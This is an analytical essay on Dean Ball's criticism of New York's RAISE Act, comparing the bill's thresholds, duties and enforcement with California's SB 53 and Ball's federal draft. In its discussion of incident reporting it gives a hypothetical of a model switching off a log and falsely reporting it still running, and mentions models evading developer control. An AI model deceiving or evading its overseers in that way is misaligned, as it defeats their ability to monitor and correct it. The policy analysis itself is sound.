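# Dean Ball's criticism of New York's RAISE Act

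## What the RAISE Act required when the legislature passed it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law on the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models. Two Democrats sponsored it: State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose district is on the East Side of Manhattan, according to Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act* (2025). Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, spent much of his career at think tanks that work on state and local policy, and served in the Trump White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. In 2024 he was an early opponent of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. He gave a mixed verdict on the RAISE Act in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, published on 21 August 2025. The legislature had passed the bill on 12 June,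 and Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on it.

The bill Ball criticized was S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly, with identical text. It is five pages long, and about half of it is definitions.

### Which developers the bill covered

The duties applied only to "large developers", a term whose definition depended on another term, "frontier model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that both chambers passed, included two ways for a model to qualify as a frontier model. Under the main one, the model's training had to take more than 10^26 computational operations (single arithmetic steps), and the computing power, or compute, had to cost more than $100 million.

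The bill's definition of compute cost counted only the final training run, valued at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it. Preliminary experiments, abandoned runs, salaries and data did not count. Because a model had to meet both conditions, cheaper computing would have shrunk the bill's reach over time. Once 10^26 operations cost $80 million, for example, the bill would no longer cover a run of that size. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading written soon after the bill passed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that only one model then in existence, xAI's Grok 3, had probably crossed the 10^26 line.

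The other way to qualify as a frontier model was through knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's output, so that the smaller model has similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its compute cost more than $5 million.

A company or other private body counted as a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Three invented companies show how the definitions combine.

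- The first spends $150 million on a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It has a frontier model, and that single run takes its total past $100 million. It is a large developer.
- The second carries out a run of the same size for $99 million. Its model is not a frontier model, so the company owes nothing. It could do the same every year and stay outside, because the $100 million total counts only money spent on frontier models and it has none.
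- The third spends $6 million distilling the first company's model. The result is a frontier model, since $6 million is more than $5 million. But the company has spent only $6 million of the $100 million that makes a large developer, so it owes nothing either. It would need seventeen such distillations, $102 million in all, before the bill reached it.

So the distillation clause mattered mostly for companies that the bill already covered. If the first company spent $6 million making a cheaper version of its own flagship, all of the bill's duties would apply to that version too, but none would if it spent $4 million. thezvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro which other companies might spend more than $5 million on distillation, and got a forecast of about six by 2029, in addition to the roughly six American companies training frontier models from scratch. Spending that much would not by itself have made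 any of those distillers a large developer.

Bores gave a shorter version in TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), saying the bill applied to those who spend over $100 million on a model's final training run. That is close enough for most purposes, but it omits companies that qualified by making many distilled models. It also omits anyone who acquired the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model and so took over the seller's obligations. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt only for academic research, so the exemption would not have covered selling access to a model.

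The bill applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it covered developers based elsewhere, such as a Californian company whose chatbot New Yorkers can use. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups, but thezvi replied that none of them would have to do anything. Under the bill's definitions, that is true of any startup that has not spent $100 million on frontier models.

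### What counted as critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill refers to "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways.

One route was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the other was conduct by the model itself. For the second route, the model had to act "with no meaningful human intervention", and its conduct had to be something that would, if a person did it, be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. thezvi's summary presents these conditions as alternatives, but the bill required both. For example, if a model broke into a bank's systems on its own and did $1 billion of damage, that could be critical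 harm. The same damage would not qualify if a criminal gang used the model as a tool at each step, because people would be meaningfully involved and the attack would not use one of the listed weapons.

If a person used the model to cause harm, such as a terrorist building a pathogen, the developer was responsible only if three further conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

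### What a large developer had to do

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe:

- reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm
- cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers
- in detail, the procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, including whether it could evade the control of its developer or user

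The protocol also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Beyond that, the developer chose the content. No official had to approve the protocol, and the bill prescribed no particular test. The bill also had no separate clause requiring developers to follow their own protocols, so that obligation depended on the word "implement".

The developer then had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The developer could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, or information that other laws made confidential. The two agencies could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Each year the developer had to review the protocol against its models' new capabilities and industry best practices, and publish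 the new version if it made material changes.

The developer did not have to publish its tests or their results, but it had to record them in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The sponsor's press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), went further than the bill and listed "risk evaluations" among the things companies would have to publish.

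Two of the duties governed conduct rather than paperwork. A large developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. The bill did not define "unreasonable". The developer would first judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and if the attorney general disagreed, a court would decide.

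The bill also defined "deploy" broadly, covering both using a frontier model and making it available to others. It made exceptions for training, developing and evaluating the model, and for complying with federal or state law. On a literal reading, a company that used an unreleased model for its own accounting had deployed it. thezvi read the term more narrowly, as giving outsiders access.

The last major duty was to report safety incidents. An event could qualify in either of two ways. A known case of critical harm always did. Short of that, the event had to be of a listed kind and had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The list had four entries:

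- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request
- theft, leak, escape, malicious use or unauthorized access involving the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model what it is)
- critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

The requirement of evidence accounts for most of the incidents that developers need not report. If a contractor borrows a colleague's login to have a frontier model draft emails, the use is unauthorized, but the developer need not report it because it isn't evidence of a danger of mass casualties. The developer must report an incident in which a thief copies the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen.

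A company had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had happened. The report went to the attorney general and the homeland security division, and had to contain the date, the reasons the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. To show how light this requirement was, thezvi wrote a two-sentence sample report, which said that someone had gained unauthorized access to a frontier model on a given Tuesday and that this made the company more worried about future unauthorized access. The sample's length was about right, but its second sentence would probably not have met the requirement, because the company had to connect the event to critical harm, not just to more unauthorized access. The reports did not go to the public, although Crouse (2025) wrote in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage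 as New York Approves RAISE Act* that companies would have to inform consumers.

### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. The office could sue for a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, depending on severity. It could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. It could do either even if no one had been harmed. Violations included failing to publish a protocol and knowingly making a false or materially misleading statement in one.

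The bill created no right for private parties to sue over a violation. But it left other law unchanged, so anyone injured by a model could still have brought any claim existing law allowed.

### What legislators cut, and how they voted

Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* described it at the time as inspired by SB 1047. The original print, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposed considerably heavier requirements than the text that passed.

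| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| First-time developers | Protocol due before training | Protocol due before deployment |
| Compute that counted toward cost | All compute used in training | Final training run only |
| Human role in a crime by the model | "Limited" | "No meaningful" |
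| Maximum penalty | 5% of the developer's total compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |

An outside firm would have had access to unredacted material for the audit, and the lead auditor would have had to sign the results. The whistleblower section barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the company or the attorney general about a danger, even if the company was breaking no law. It counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees, and it set a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee, payable to the employee who suffered retaliation.

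The new penalties favoured the biggest companies. The old and new maximums are equal at $200 million of compute, where 5% is $10 million and 15% is $30 million. A developer that had spent $1 billion on its frontier models would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the original bill, five times the later cap. A few other changes made the bill stricter. The passed text required developers to send protocols and incident reports to the homeland security division as well, and dropped an exception for cases where the bill's requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

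Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's first amended print, A, to 3 June and its second, B, to 9 June, three days before the vote. According to a reader's comment under thezvi's post, the B print dropped the whistleblower section that was still in the A print. Less than two weeks after the bill passed, Bores discussed how amendments had cut it back in Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025).

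The Assembly passed the bill by 119 votes to 22 and the Senate by 58 to 1. By thezvi's breakdown, Democrats voted 95 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 1 in the Senate, while Republicans voted 24 to 22 in the Assembly and 21 to 0 in the Senate. Bores could therefore claim, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the support of most Republicans and nearly every Democrat, though the Republican majority in the Assembly, where Bores sits, was two votes.

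### Three texts under one name

The bill as introduced, the bill as passed and the law as finally amended are three different texts, and people often confuse them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) cited the superseded A print on the day of the vote, and *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) did the same a week later. Monday Morning Memo (2025), a newsletter on New York politics, wrongly credited the passed bill with protecting whistleblowers. Ball correctly noted that the RAISE Act had no audit requirement, but he said it otherwise mostly matched a sketch of California's SB 53 that included whistleblower protections.

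The third text is the easiest to mistake for the second. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Gounardes's announcement that day, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), still identified the law by its June bill numbers. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. A later New York State Senate bill made them by repealing the June text, article 44-B of the general business law, and enacting a new article with the same number and title.

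## Ball's objections and how they hold up

Ball surveyed state AI legislation in an August 2025 post in Hyperdimensional. Lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but he thought the vast majority were harmless and counted only several dozen that would regulate anything of substance. From those, he examined laws on AI in mental health and on frontier AI. He knew of only two frontier bills, RAISE and California's SB 53, though *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) had already described another in Michigan. He assessed RAISE and SB 53 together, and some of his criticisms concern only SB 53, so readers need to check each one against RAISE's text.

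### What Ball credited

Ball's praise is easiest to understand alongside his anger at the mental health laws of Nevada and Illinois. Nevada's AB 406 forbids developers to claim, even implicitly, that their models can provide professional mental health care. The Illinois law forbids companies to offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it defines therapy to include any service designed to improve a person's mental health. Ball imagined a user who tells a chatbot that they feel depressed and lonely and asks for help improving their mood. As he read the two laws, the chatbot would have to refuse. He could not see how any company would manage that, let alone one that publishes its model for others to run. He likened the laws to protection rackets and wrote that they alarmed him much more than SB 53 or RAISE did.

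By contrast, Ball thought SB 53 and RAISE mostly reflected an understanding of what AI developers can do, and he liked that the bills left technical methods to the developers. He also saw a diplomatic use for them. He considered the nominally voluntary Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act much more intensive, and thought the state laws were "just regulatory enough" for the United States to offer other governments a lighter alternative and, over time, bring even the EU closer to it.

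Ball also praised the bills for "entity-based" thresholds, which depend on the company rather than the model and catch the largest developers with little risk to small ones. RAISE did spare small firms, but it was only partly entity-based, because it covered companies based on the models they had trained. The July amendments to SB 53 included a purer entity test, annual revenue above $100 million. A supporter of RAISE pointed out in December 2025, in *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, that the difference could matter for a lab like Safe Superintelligence Inc., which plans no revenue in the near future but could plausibly train a frontier model.

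### How far RAISE aligns with SB 53

Ball summarized SB 53 in five points and wrote that RAISE "mostly aligns" with them, except that it lacks audits and a public computing cluster. The table compares RAISE as passed with SB 53 as it stood after a committee hearing on 16 July, five weeks before his post. The California column is based on *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing.

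| | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, after the July hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden, but the developer must publish its reasons |
| Standard for the protocol | Protections must "appropriately reduce" the risk | None; the developer describes what it does |
| Test results | Kept on file | Published with each new model |
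| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | Every year from 2030 |

Ball does not discuss the release ban or the duty to reduce risk "appropriately", though both bear on his argument. He wrote that under these laws developers alone determine what their protocols should be. That was accurate for California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, described SB 53 similarly in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), saying that developers would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them. By the committee's account, developers only had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. A company could apparently have disclosed that it did very little. It could even have released a model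 that posed a catastrophic risk, provided it explained the decision.

In New York, the developer chose its methods but did not make the final decision on whether they were good enough. thezvi imagined a protocol in which Meta announces that it runs no tests and will publish its model's weights anyway. He thought Meta could write that, but the attorney general might notice and sue.

RAISE went further than what Ball called "pseudoregulatory" law, meaning public regulation of a company's private rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out in July that only New York's bill restricted deployment. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* called it arguably the more ambitious of the two bills. The courts would have determined how demanding its "unreasonable risk" standard was. Encode, an advocacy group that also sponsored SB 53, argues that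 existing law already gives the term a well-understood meaning. In other fields, though, courts can usually look to a long record of accidents and settled industry custom, and little of either existed for a model that might help someone build a pathogen.

### Catastrophic risks before everyday harms

SB 53 and RAISE both deal with rare disasters. Ball objected that in 2025 such disasters were not the main observable way AI was harming the public. He thought laws about them would create path dependency, meaning that early choices would steer later ones. He also doubted that either bill would convince voters that AI had been regulated. He expected the sponsors to agree with him and to have many more bills in mind, which also worried him.

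This applies fully to RAISE, which covered fewer dangers than SB 53. The July text of SB 53 included cyberattacks that a model only assisted, while RAISE covered only those that a model carried out on its own. In his op-ed, Bores, the sponsor of RAISE, cited dark-web posts that appeared within hours of the release of Hexstrike-AI, a security-testing tool, and discussed using it against unpatched flaws in business software. If criminals directed the tool themselves, the damage would not have been critical harm under his bill. He also cited MIT students with no science background who used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to acquire them. That example is closer to what the bill covered, but it is evidence of what models can do, and Ball was writing about the harm they were already doing.

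Encode published replies to arguments it expected from industry groups, including the argument that these risks are too speculative to act on. It answered that one by quoting OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts the danger, but Ball's complaint was about priorities. He found the risks "believable enough" and thought governments should take the job of managing them seriously.

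Bores came closer to addressing that complaint later in 2025, in a Tech Brew interview titled *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*. Asked why he had focused on catastrophic harm, he said RAISE was one of many bills. He said he had others on deepfakes and data transparency, and colleagues had bills on the workforce, but nobody else was really dealing with the extreme cases.

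His answer confirms Ball's forecast about the sponsors but weakens the worry about path dependency. If New York's legislators are already working on deepfakes and jobs, a law on catastrophic risk has not limited them to one set of dangers. Ball could still worry that they will copy the law's design, in which a few giant companies write their own plans, in areas where it fits badly.

### Duties that are easy to tighten

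Ball liked that developers wrote their own rules but thought the arrangement was fragile. Once a statute requires companies to describe their safety practices, a later legislature can keep adding to what they must describe until the requirements amount to instructions. To show that the line between disclosure and instruction was already blurring, he quoted a long passage on incident response that required a developer to disclose how it would monitor and respond to incidents, whom it would notify and how soon, and whether it could promptly shut down copies of a model it controlled.

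That passage is from SB 53, and RAISE had nothing like it. Its history partly supports Ball. The July committee amendments added the part about shutting down copies, along with audits and a duty to disclose the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous. The committee stressed that developers only had to disclose whether they could shut a model down. SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. Ball expected pseudoregulation to grow this way, one disclosure at a time. But within two months the passage had shrunk, and developers had to describe only their approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", according to the committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

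RAISE also became less demanding before it passed. Bores told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and went through several rounds of their edits. But bargaining before a vote is weak evidence of what legislators will do once a law is in place, and the supporters' own statements lend weight to Ball's fear that RAISE would lead to further regulation. Bores said it would be "a failure" if RAISE were still the only standard in five or ten years, and he hoped that states would learn from it and that a federal standard would follow. thezvi called the bill insufficient on its own. *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, a LessWrong post, predicts that neither law will do much alone and calls starting small and working up "a classic political strategy".

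Still, New York could impose prescriptive rules on AI developers with or without a transparency law to build on. The legal scholar Peter Salib had already complained, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), that Ball's arguments against SB 1047 easily became objections to any law at all. An existing statute does make prescriptive rules easier to add, because it supplies the definitions and the enforcer. The June text of RAISE already went partway toward such rules, since its safeguards duty and release ban would have let an attorney general demand more of a developer without new legislation.

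### Too many incident reports

Ball guessed that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was too broad and would produce "a ton of mandatory reports" to California's attorney general. He objected to a clause that covered any case in which a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. He proposed deleting the clause or limiting it to deception that poses a material risk.

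Ball's objection to the deception clause and his proposed remedy were both about California's SB 53. RAISE had no such clause, and it already had a limit of the kind he wanted, because it required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Suppose a developer uses a model to fix its own software, and the model switches off a log and then reports that the log is still running. Under SB 53's July wording, the developer would probably have had to report this, however trivial the software. Under RAISE, it would first have had to decide whether the episode was evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Some engineers would say that a model deceiving its overseers is always such evidence, so the limit would not have settled every case.

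California's legislature then did roughly what Ball had suggested. By September the clause covered only deception "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The committee's analysis doesn't connect the change to his post, and attributes the overall narrowing of the bill to opponents' concerns. As *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* pointed out, RAISE then arguably had the broader definition, because it included autonomous behaviour that involved no deception.

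The supporters' defence of RAISE's reporting rules answers a different complaint from Ball's. Two months before Ball wrote, thezvi replied to people who said that a 72-hour deadline would distract a company from dealing with the incident. Besides offering his two-sentence sample report, he said that the deadline is the common one for cybersecurity breaches and that waiting longer could have serious repercussions in many cases. All of this concerns the effort of writing one report. If an overbroad definition produced hundreds of reports, the developer could still write them easily, but officials would have to find the serious ones.

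Encode points out more generally that RAISE's requirements are largely consistent with commitments companies had already made voluntarily. But it goes too far when it tells critics that RAISE "only requires developers to report on how they are testing" for severe risks, because the bill also required safeguards and restricted releases.

### Audits that become box-checking

Ball feared that yearly audits would make safety protocols less substantive over time, though he acknowledged that this objection did not apply to the RAISE Act as passed. Accountants can check a company's books against hard facts, but he wrote that in fields without such facts, auditing tends to become box-ticking. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to fill its protocol with items that are easy to tick. The July committee had anticipated a different problem, a shortage of qualified auditors, and delayed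 SB 53's audit requirement until 2030 so that the industry could grow. The 5 September amendments to SB 53 removed the audits, so about two weeks after Ball's post the objection applied to neither bill.

Even without auditors, a law that punishes a company only for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise little. RAISE guarded against this better than SB 53, because a company could violate its duty to reduce risk appropriately by adopting a protocol that promised too little.

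### Robots and other future developers

Ball directed his objection about fixed assumptions at both bills. In 2025, people took a frontier AI developer to be a company that makes purely digital systems. By 2030, he suggested, it might be a company that builds models for robots, or one that makes the robots. He wrote that the bills did not address questions such as whether the same rules should apply to a robot as to a chatbot, or whether they should differ between a school, a factory and a household, yet the bills could become society's first answer to them "almost by mistake".

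RAISE partly addressed robots. The passed text, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, defines artificial intelligence as including systems that influence "real or virtual environments". A company that trained a robot-control model above the bill's thresholds would have been a large developer, but a manufacturer that only licensed the model and put it in a machine would not. A warehouse robot that crushed one worker would have been a matter for other law, because RAISE covered only critical harm. On Ball's question, the bill would therefore have required only the same catastrophe planning for robots as for chatbots, with nothing specific to schools, factories or homes.

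Ball was right that RAISE fixed its assumptions in place, and it did so more rigidly than California's SB 53. In July, SB 53 allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer. By September, the legislature had replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department. RAISE had neither provision. Encode responds to critics who found the bill vague by arguing that broad legal standards age better than detailed technical rules. That holds for words like "appropriate" but not for the fixed thresholds of computation and cost, which determined who had to comply.

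Bores defended state lawmaking in general by arguing that states revise their laws quickly. He told Tech Brew that New York passed 774 laws in 2023 while Congress passed 27, and that the state regularly lets laws expire, renews them and changes them. RAISE had no expiry date, so any revision would have needed a new vote. The prospect of quick revision was unlikely to reassure Ball, who also feared that later legislatures would change the law too readily. His two fears are compatible only if it is better to hold off legislating.

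### Whom the laws help

Ball ended his list by asking who gains certainty or clarity from these laws, whose problems they solve, and what the elevator pitch to the taxpayer is. He did not think there was an especially compelling answer for either bill.

Ball's own post partly answers the question of who benefits. American AI companies do if the laws help the United States persuade Europe to adopt lighter rules. If governments should take rare disasters seriously, the laws also help the potential victims, though nobody can name them in advance. By October, Ball wrote that frontier risks were large enough to merit "modest policy action" in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a post on federal law that does not mention RAISE. As for taxpayers, thezvi cites 84% support for RAISE among New Yorkers but admits that few of them gave it much thought.

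Bores made the fullest case in the op-ed, which he published after California had enacted SB 53. He was responding to the industry's claim that regulation drives companies away, and he does not mention Ball. In his example, Company A spends six months testing a model for safety, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's market. Company A then tests its next model for only three months, and later models for two and then one. By this reasoning, a legal minimum helps developers that want to be careful, because it stops rivals from gaining an advantage by doing less to ensure safety. Gounardes had made the same point more briefly in June, noting that many companies had promised safety plans but no law required them.

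Bores cites New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017 and extended data-security duties to any business handling New Yorkers' information in 2019. The attorney general can sue companies that fall short, and has won cases and settlements. Bores adds that Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware. This is good evidence that companies will put up with such rules, but he offers no figures on whether breaches became rarer.

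It is harder to say whether RAISE would have stopped Company B, because the bill set no minimum period of testing. B could have written a three-month procedure into its protocol, published it and followed it. Publication might have embarrassed B, and thezvi expected outsiders to use the published protocols to press for better ones. To compel B to do more, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that B's protections did not appropriately reduce the risk, or that the release itself was unreasonably dangerous. Bores's answer to Ball's question therefore depends on these two provisions, which Ball passed over. Bores understates the second, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, when he describes it as covering models that developers' "own tests find" too dangerous. The text had no such limit, so a company could not have escaped the ban by declining to test.

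## Ball's federal proposal and the case for state laws

Six weeks after he reviewed the RAISE Act, Ball proposed a federal law that he would have preferred. In *Be It Enacted*, a Hyperdimensional post on 2 October 2025, he suggested that Congress make the largest AI companies publish how they manage risk and, in exchange, stop states from regulating AI developers in four areas for three years. Ball (2025) turned the proposal into a complete draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

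### What the proposal contains

Ball would leave compensation for harm to the common law, the judge-made rules that let an injured person sue a careless company. Internet platforms have often avoided such suits because of Section 230, a federal liability shield. Ball argued that AI developers are far more exposed, so a new liability statute is unnecessary. His draft only asks courts to consider how a developer distributed its model and whether anyone had "material control" of it when the harm occurred. If a stranger downloads a model, alters it and uses it for fraud, a court would weigh the developer's lack of control, but the developer would gain no new defence.

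The draft would require a developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months to publish a safety and security framework, the counterpart of RAISE's safety and security protocol. A developer with 25 million monthly users in the United States, or with a language model meant mainly for children, would have to publish a model specification. This document describes how the developer intends its model to behave, including which rules users cannot override, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and how the company identifies and protects minors.

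Ball set separate thresholds because the two documents suit different businesses. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users to meet one threshold but not the research budget to meet the other. Safe Superintelligence has the budget but no product, and Ball thought the public should know how it approaches risk. A supporter of RAISE feared that California's revenue test would miss Safe Superintelligence, but Ball's spending test would cover it.

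The model specification also addresses Ball's complaint that RAISE and SB 53 left out harms people could already see. He thought it covered what worries families most, such as how a chatbot responds when a child mentions suicide. The draft would require companies to publish their policy for such conversations, which RAISE did not, but would let them decide what that policy is.

In return, for three years states could not regulate AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still apply general laws on fraud, privacy or civil rights, and they could regulate the people who use AI, for instance by keeping it out of schools. The disclosure duties would be permanent.

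Ball argued that AI was too new for lawmakers to know what to require, and that the number of state laws would distract developers even if the laws did not conflict. He cited the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and admitted that they don't agree on rules for AI. He also wrote that his doubts about getting preemption through Congress had grown since he left the White House.

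### The draft compared with the June bill

| | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Ball's federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | Developers that spend $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
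| How the harm comes about | Listed weapons, or a crime by the model with "no meaningful" human intervention | Listed weapons, a cyberattack, a crime by the model with "limited" human intervention, or a model evading control |
| Contents of the safety plan | Protections, cybersecurity, testing and responsible staff | Twelve subjects, most with several parts |
| When the plan is due | Before deployment | 180 days after enactment, or 120 days after a company's audited accounts show it has crossed the threshold |
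| Incident reports | To two state agencies within 72 hours | No direct duty, but the plan must state what the developer will report |
| Release ban | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Enforcer | New York's attorney general | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

The two thresholds would cover different companies. For example, RAISE would have covered a startup that spends $700 million in three years, including $150 million on a single training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, but Ball's draft would not. A company that spends $1.2 billion on researchers, data and experiments, and whose largest run costs $80 million, would fall under Ball's draft but not RAISE. Ball's test is also harder to avoid as computing gets cheaper, because it counts salaries and data.

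The draft covers more dangers than RAISE, because it includes cyberattacks that people direct as well as those a model carries out alone. But it would require much less of a developer that had identified a danger. The developer would have to publish its criteria for stopping, but would not have to meet a separate standard for whether they were good enough, as it would under RAISE. An injured person could still sue afterwards. The timing is also looser, because a company already above the spending threshold could release a model soon after enactment and publish its framework up to 120 days later.

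### How prescriptive the draft is

Ball had quoted SB 53's passage on incident response as a sign that disclosure was turning into instruction. His own draft repeats the passage almost in full, including whether and how the developer can "promptly shut down hosted copies", although California had cut most of it by then. The draft also counts a model deceiving its developer outside a test as a critical safety incident, without the limit to material risk that he had asked California to add. The missing limit matters less here than it did in SB 53, because the draft's definition only affects what a company must plan for.

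Ball could answer that having to describe a practice is different from having to adopt it. That works for the shutdown item, since a company could truthfully write that it has no such ability. But the framework must set criteria for stopping training and deployment, so a company without any would have to invent them. The framework, which is far more specific than RAISE's protocol was, must also cover named executives, the separation of safety testing from product work, and records of where data and code came from.

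The draft could also become stricter without another vote in Congress. The Commerce Department could publish voluntary guidance on evaluations, mitigations and security, and the FTC could then incorporate that guidance into binding rules. The draft directs the FTC to keep its rules narrow, which offers some protection. But Ball had warned that later legislatures would tighten disclosure laws, and under his draft an agency could do so. The draft also requires more documentation from developers than RAISE did, though it prescribes less of what they must achieve.

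### Whether the bar would reach RAISE

The draft's definition of "disclosure mandates" includes requirements to disclose an AI system's capabilities, limitations or safety assessments. RAISE's duty to publish a safety protocol almost certainly fits that definition. It also meets the draft's condition that a state law must regulate development, training, evaluation or release, because the protocol deals with testing and release. It is less clear that RAISE's duty to report incidents meets both conditions. The reports disclose information to the state, but a duty to report the theft of a model's weights does not obviously regulate any of those activities.

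The operative clause of Ball's draft bars state laws in only four areas: disclosure, pricing, discrimination and mental health. RAISE's safeguards duty and release ban fall outside all four, so on a literal reading, the bar could have removed the act's transparency rules and left its two most demanding provisions in place. Ball probably did not intend this. The draft's opening declarations criticize state laws on model release in general, and a court might use them to read the bar more widely.

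Ball's summary and his statutory text also differ on existing laws. Under the summary in Hyperdimensional, no covered state law may be "enacted" during the three years, which would leave earlier laws alone. Under the draft, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. California had signed SB 53 only days before, and could have kept enforcing it under the summary but might have had to stop under the draft. RAISE was still unsigned, so its treatment would have depended on whether New York or Congress acted first. The draft does not define "new", which could mean new since the federal act or new compared with older general law.

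### Salib's case for taking the law on offer

In June 2025, two months before Ball's August post, Salib argued that critics like Ball were holding out for a law that nobody was offering. He was criticizing Ball's commentaries on SB 1047, a 2024 article in which Ball and Alan Rozenshtein called for federal preemption, and a critique of RAISE by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law.

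Frazier (2025) made four main objections in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*. Big labs could treat the penalties as a cost of doing business, while smaller ones might not survive them. The attorney general's office, short of staff and expertise, might target the smaller labs because they would be easier to beat. Words like "reasonable" and "appropriately" were too vague, and judges with little training in AI would decide what they meant in early cases that later courts would feel bound to follow. Frazier also argued that there were too few qualified auditors.

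The last objection no longer applied when the bill passed, because legislators had removed the audit requirement. The first objection has some force even among the companies the bill covered. A $10 million fine equals 10% of compute spending for a developer that has spent $100 million, but only 0.1% for one that has spent $10 billion. But the bill did not cover ordinary startups. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) overlooked this when it warned that the record-keeping might push startups out of the market.

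Salib accepted that such criticisms were not exactly wrong, but he replied that they apply to any law. Every statute has vague terms, every regulator has limited resources, and every fine weighs more on a small firm than a large one. He argued that a critic who wanted to reject RAISE therefore had to describe a better law and give some reason to expect it. He thought RAISE did well by the critics' own standards because it spared small companies, let developers choose their methods, capped the penalties and barred private lawsuits. He expected the average bill from Congress to be worse.

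He then addressed the concern that states would create a patchwork of conflicting laws. No state had yet enacted a law on catastrophic AI risk, so RAISE would have no similar state law to conflict with. Other states could copy RAISE more easily than write something incompatible, and if they did pass conflicting laws, Congress could still preempt them then.

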